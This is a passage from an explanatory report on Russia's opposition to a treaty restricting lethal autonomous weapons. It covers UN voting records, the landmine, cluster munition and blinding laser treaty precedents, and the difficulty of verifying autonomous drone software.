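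This evidence does not prove that Russia's weapons explain its policy. Russia opposed every kind of limit in 2017, long before the V2U appeared, so it cannot originally have been protecting that drone, though it might have wanted to keep the option of building one. In May 2023 a Russian diplomat came close to acknowledging other aims, saying that many delegations gave priority to human control but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". In the part of the remark that Hiebert quotes, the diplomat did not specify those priorities.

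Distrust of Western-led rules plausibly explains part of Russia's record, particularly its rejection of "responsible" military AI. It explains Russia's refusal of a treaty less well, because the treaty's sponsors included Brazil, Mexico and Panama, and the United States was on Russia's side.

Russia's dependence on foreign electronics may be another reason, though Postnikov did not give it. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and found that more than half came from American companies. A treaty that restricted technology transfers could give exporters another reason to cut Russia off. Russia's June paper objected to "discriminatory" export controls.

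Russian officials have also been slow to regulate AI at home. In February 2025 a deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said it was "not yet the moment" for legislation, wording very similar to that of Russia's diplomats in Geneva. In March 2026 the government published a draft AI law for public discussion, and the draft exempts defence and security. By then Moscow considered the technology mature enough to regulate for civilians, so a general dislike of early rules does not explain its caution about military AI. The obvious explanation is that it wants to preserve military freedom of action. However, many governments exempt their armies from civilian technology laws, so this evidence too is only suggestive.

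Russia's bargaining looks more like an attempt to keep all its options than a defence of the V2U. A government that mainly wanted to protect particular drones could offer to accept some limits in return for exemptions. In November the Russian delegation instead reportedly refused even to mention "prohibitions and restrictions" in a mandate that bound nobody to a treaty.

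## Whether a treaty could be made, and would work, without Russia

Any party to the CCW can block a decision, but governments that want prohibitions could write them without Russia's agreement by negotiating elsewhere. They could have the UN General Assembly call a treaty conference, or organise one among themselves. Bruun and colleagues describe both routes but found that in 2025 most states preferred the CCW for the time being. The expert group now has until 2028 to draft an instrument, and many governments will probably want to see its draft before they try another route.

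### Negotiations called by the General Assembly

Any UN member can propose a resolution that convenes a treaty conference. The General Assembly's First Committee, where all 193 members deal with disarmament, votes on such drafts each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* puts the threshold for adoption at a simple majority. Opponents might argue that a weapons treaty is one of the "important questions" for which the UN Charter requires two thirds of the votes cast.

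The resolution would provide UN staff and money and set the conference's dates and, ideally, its voting rules, but it would not bind any state to a treaty. The treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. Some lawyers would add that a widely accepted rule can become customary law, which binds all states, but a state that objects from the start, as Russia has, can usually escape it.

Whether Russia could block a treaty depends on the voting rules. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, was negotiated by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined. China also abstained but joined in 2020. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records Cuba still complaining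 that the vote had been "premature" and that the treaty favoured exporters.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to start negotiations, with Russia and the United States opposed. The following July, 122 states adopted the treaty, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

### How states have voted on autonomous weapons

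The Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Russia's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against both times |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Against both times |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against both times |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Normally votes in December | Unconfirmed |

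The committee and plenary figures differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. The committee totals for 2023 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the 2024 total comes from Human Rights Watch (2024). The committee voted again in October 2026, the month of Postnikov's interview, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the result. Postnikov told Interfax nothing to suggest that Russia had changed its position.

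Bruun and colleagues record that Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, while China and Nicaragua abstained. The UN's catalogue entry for the vote, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists all three as additional sponsors, which is almost certainly a clerical error. The other opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States, which had voted in favour a year earlier.

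These majorities overstate the support for a treaty because the resolutions required so little. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General. The next one arranged two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution scheduled no new meeting and only urged the CCW parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but told the committee that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and that it opposed any parallel process. Russia voted no because it thought the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group.

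A resolution that launched negotiations would lose some of the 163 supporters. If a third of them voted no, along with half a dozen existing opponents, it would still pass by about 109 to 60, a clear simple majority but just short of two thirds.

### The separate resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor another resolution, on military AI more broadly. The plenary adopted the 2025 version by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats had supported a similar text in 2024 but saw the 2025 version as taking "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime".

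The resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, open to all governments. Most of those present wanted a permanent UN process on military AI, and many favoured a working group that any member could join. The United States did not attend. Russia did, and said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus, was inclusive and engaged all the big powers. But *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". The participants agreed on little except that they should consult further.

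Russia used the meeting to attack the REAIM summits as "destructive". Just Security says Russia was not invited to them because of its invasion of Ukraine, which supports its complaint that it was excluded. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum. The United States had kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026 by objecting to an agenda item on new technology, and Just Security raises the possibility that Russia's proposal was mischievous.

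The exchange illustrates the limits of the Assembly's power. A majority called the meeting over the objections of Russia and the United States, but could not make the Americans attend or the Russians agree to anything. If a dialogue must engage every major power, as Russia asked, any one of them can stall it by not attending. The sponsors could try to attract both governments with a working group that decides by consensus, but they would then face the same difficulty they have in the CCW.

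### A conference of willing states

The other route needs no vote. Any government can invite others to negotiate a treaty and ask them to accept its aim before they arrive.

Canada began negotiations on a landmine ban outside the CCW in October 1996, after the CCW parties had agreed to only modest new limits on landmines. It invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

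The treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, began in circumstances even closer to those of November 2026. A CCW review conference in November 2006 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo, where 46 of them promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They finished the text in Dublin in May 2008. The CCW parties kept discussing a weaker protocol until 2011, when that effort failed.

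Austria, Ireland or Mexico could start a similar process on autonomous weapons. Ireland hosted the Dublin negotiations and led the push for a protocol this November. The organisers would have to pay for the meetings and would lack the authority of a UN mandate, but they could choose their own rules and would face fewer delegations trying to prevent a result. A General Assembly conference is open to every UN member, so Russia could attend and slow the work even without a veto.

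### Whom such a treaty would change

Supporters of a treaty without the main producers expect it to work partly by making the states that join change their own weapons. Some of those states are significant military powers. Supporters also hope the treaty would make the weapons disreputable, so that states outside it would use them less, find fewer buyers and perhaps join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

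Sceptics answer that the governments most willing to give up a weapon are those least likely to misuse it. If Brazil, Austria and New Zealand renounced autonomous drones that target people, nobody in Zaporizhzhia would be safer from Russian ones. A treaty could even do harm by taking a useful weapon from a country Russia might attack while leaving Russia free to use it.

An export ban would also have limited effect on Russia. Its drones rely heavily on American electronics, and the United States would probably stay outside the treaty too. Western sanctions already forbid the sale of many of these parts, but Russia obtains them anyway.

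### What happened with mines and cluster munitions

The 1997 mine ban treaty has led its parties to destroy more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but it has not reduced the largest stockpile, which is Russia's. Countries outside the treaty are thought to hold about 45 million mines, of which Russia has around 26 million.

The effect on use was similar. Exports of anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and even the United States, which never joined the treaty, hardly used them for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But the Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaign groups, found that Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, all outside the treaty, laid mines between mid-2023 and October 2024. Russia has laid them across Ukraine in enormous numbers.

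The Monitor recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999. The figure fell to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose above 6,000 in 2024. The treaty was not the only cause of the fall, because wars ended in Angola and Sri Lanka and donors paid for clearance. Much of the rise came from fighting in countries such as Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar, and from armed groups that make their own mines and do not sign treaties, so it does not prove that the treaty failed. The figures are consistent with a treaty that changed the behaviour of most governments but did little for people living where other governments or armed groups still use mines.

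Parties to the cluster munition convention have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million weapons containing 179 million small bombs. Britain had fired such weapons in Iraq in 2003, five years before it signed, so membership is not limited to countries that never used them. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Recorded casualties worldwide reached 1,172 in 2022, mostly in Ukraine, and fell to 314 in 2024. These counts miss many victims, but they leave little doubt that the convention did not protect civilians in a war between two countries outside it.

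Both sides can therefore find support in these treaties. The sceptics' case is somewhat stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for mines. Many armies already saw anti-personnel mines as an old weapon of limited value, whereas they see autonomy as a way to overcome jamming and are spending more on it every year.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia and cited the Russian threat as their reason. Poland and Lithuania have since announced plans to make mines again.

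Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war stays bound by the treaty until the fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

These governments had obeyed the ban for years and gave it up when they thought war with a non-member had become likely. The same worry may already affect the debate on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's record of its 2024 plenary vote, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the 15 abstentions. By 2025 only Poland of the six still abstained. But a vote for more talks does not require these countries to give up any weapons, and they would look much harder at a treaty that did.

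Around 160 countries remain in the mine ban, including Norway, which also borders Russia and has announced that it will stay. A two-tier treaty would require less of Russia's neighbours than the mine ban did. Poland could keep autonomous weapons that attack tanks, radars and missiles, but would have to give up those that attack infantry. It might well refuse while Russia kept such weapons, and negotiators might have to offer a longer transition or an easier exit.

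NATO members would also want a clause that lets them fight alongside allies who have not joined, like the one in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Without it, few of them would sign a treaty that the United States had refused.

### Blinding lasers, a ban that Russia joined

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best argument for waiting until Russia agrees. A Chinese state company was already advertising a laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army was developing one too. The parties still adopted the ban by consensus, with Russia taking part, and Russia accepted it in 1999. No army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a standard weapon since.

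Russia could accept the protocol on blinding lasers because it was narrow. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but armies may still make and store them. Rangefinders, lasers that guide bombs and lasers that attack optical equipment remain legal, even if they sometimes blind a soldier by accident.

The comparison with autonomous weapons holds in some respects. Machines that pick out people to kill are still rare, if any are in service at all, and negotiators could ban them while leaving a large class of related weapons legal. Many soldiers would presumably dislike facing them, as they disliked the idea of being blinded.

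The ban on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons because autonomy has more military value. An army that gave up blinding lasers could shoot the same enemy with a rifle, but it has no such easy substitute for autonomy when the enemy jams its radio links. A ban based on what a weapon was designed to do would also work badly, because new software can turn a drone designed to hunt trucks against people.

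The protocol also shows how the need for consensus can narrow a ban. If Russia agreed to a similar ban on autonomous weapons, it might cover only machines that nobody wants, such as ones that no operator can switch off. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is already almost that narrow. A broad treaty without Russia could protect more people than a narrow one with it, provided that enough countries with substantial arms industries joined.

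### Checking what the software does

Autonomy is much harder to inspect than mines, which an inspector can count in a warehouse and watch being destroyed. Two drones with the same airframe, camera and computer may differ only in a single setting that determines whether a pilot must confirm the target. An army could show inspectors the version that requires confirmation and load the other one later the same day.

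Armies would also resist showing the software, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognised a truck could learn how to fool it. Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to predict how a drone would behave in the field by examining its neural network. They would have to test the software, and the army could keep a different version for war.

Some rules are easier to check than others. The V2Us recovered in late 2025 had no means of outside communication, so investigators were confident that nobody could have called them off. They could use similar evidence from wreckage to check a rule that every weapon must carry a working link to an operator. Battery size and fuel also give a rough upper limit on how long and how far a drone can search. It is much harder to tell from a burnt circuit board whether the software was looking for trucks or for people, though the Ukrainian specialists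 who examined the Molniya believe they could tell that its software was looking for petrol stations.

For attacks that leave less evidence, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system of sealed records in 2013. The weapon or its control station would store the sensor data, the commands people gave and when they gave them. The army would use a program to turn each record into a short code, then deposit only the code with an international office and keep the record secret. If someone later accused the army of letting a machine choose its victims, the army could open that one record to inspectors, who would calculate the code again and compare it with the deposited one. Changing even one frame of the video would produce a different code.

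This would stop an army from rewriting the record after a scandal. The army could still deposit a false record at the start or leave some attacks out, though inspectors could compare the number of records with the number of wrecks. Many of these drones also explode on their target, so the recording would have to reach the control station before impact, and jamming can prevent that. An army might be able to document its launches well but record almost nothing of the last minute of each flight.

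Sharing information about Article 36 reviews, letting observers attend tests and having a right to investigate suspicious attacks would also help. These measures would work best among states that already wanted to comply. Outsiders could still collect evidence about Russia by studying wreckage, as Ukraine does now, but Russia would have no duty to open its records or admit inspectors.

The blinding laser protocol has no inspectors, and countries have kept to it because they had little reason to cheat. The mine ban relies mainly on annual reports by governments and on campaigners who check them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin the same way, but countries would have more reason to cheat and could hide violations more easily.
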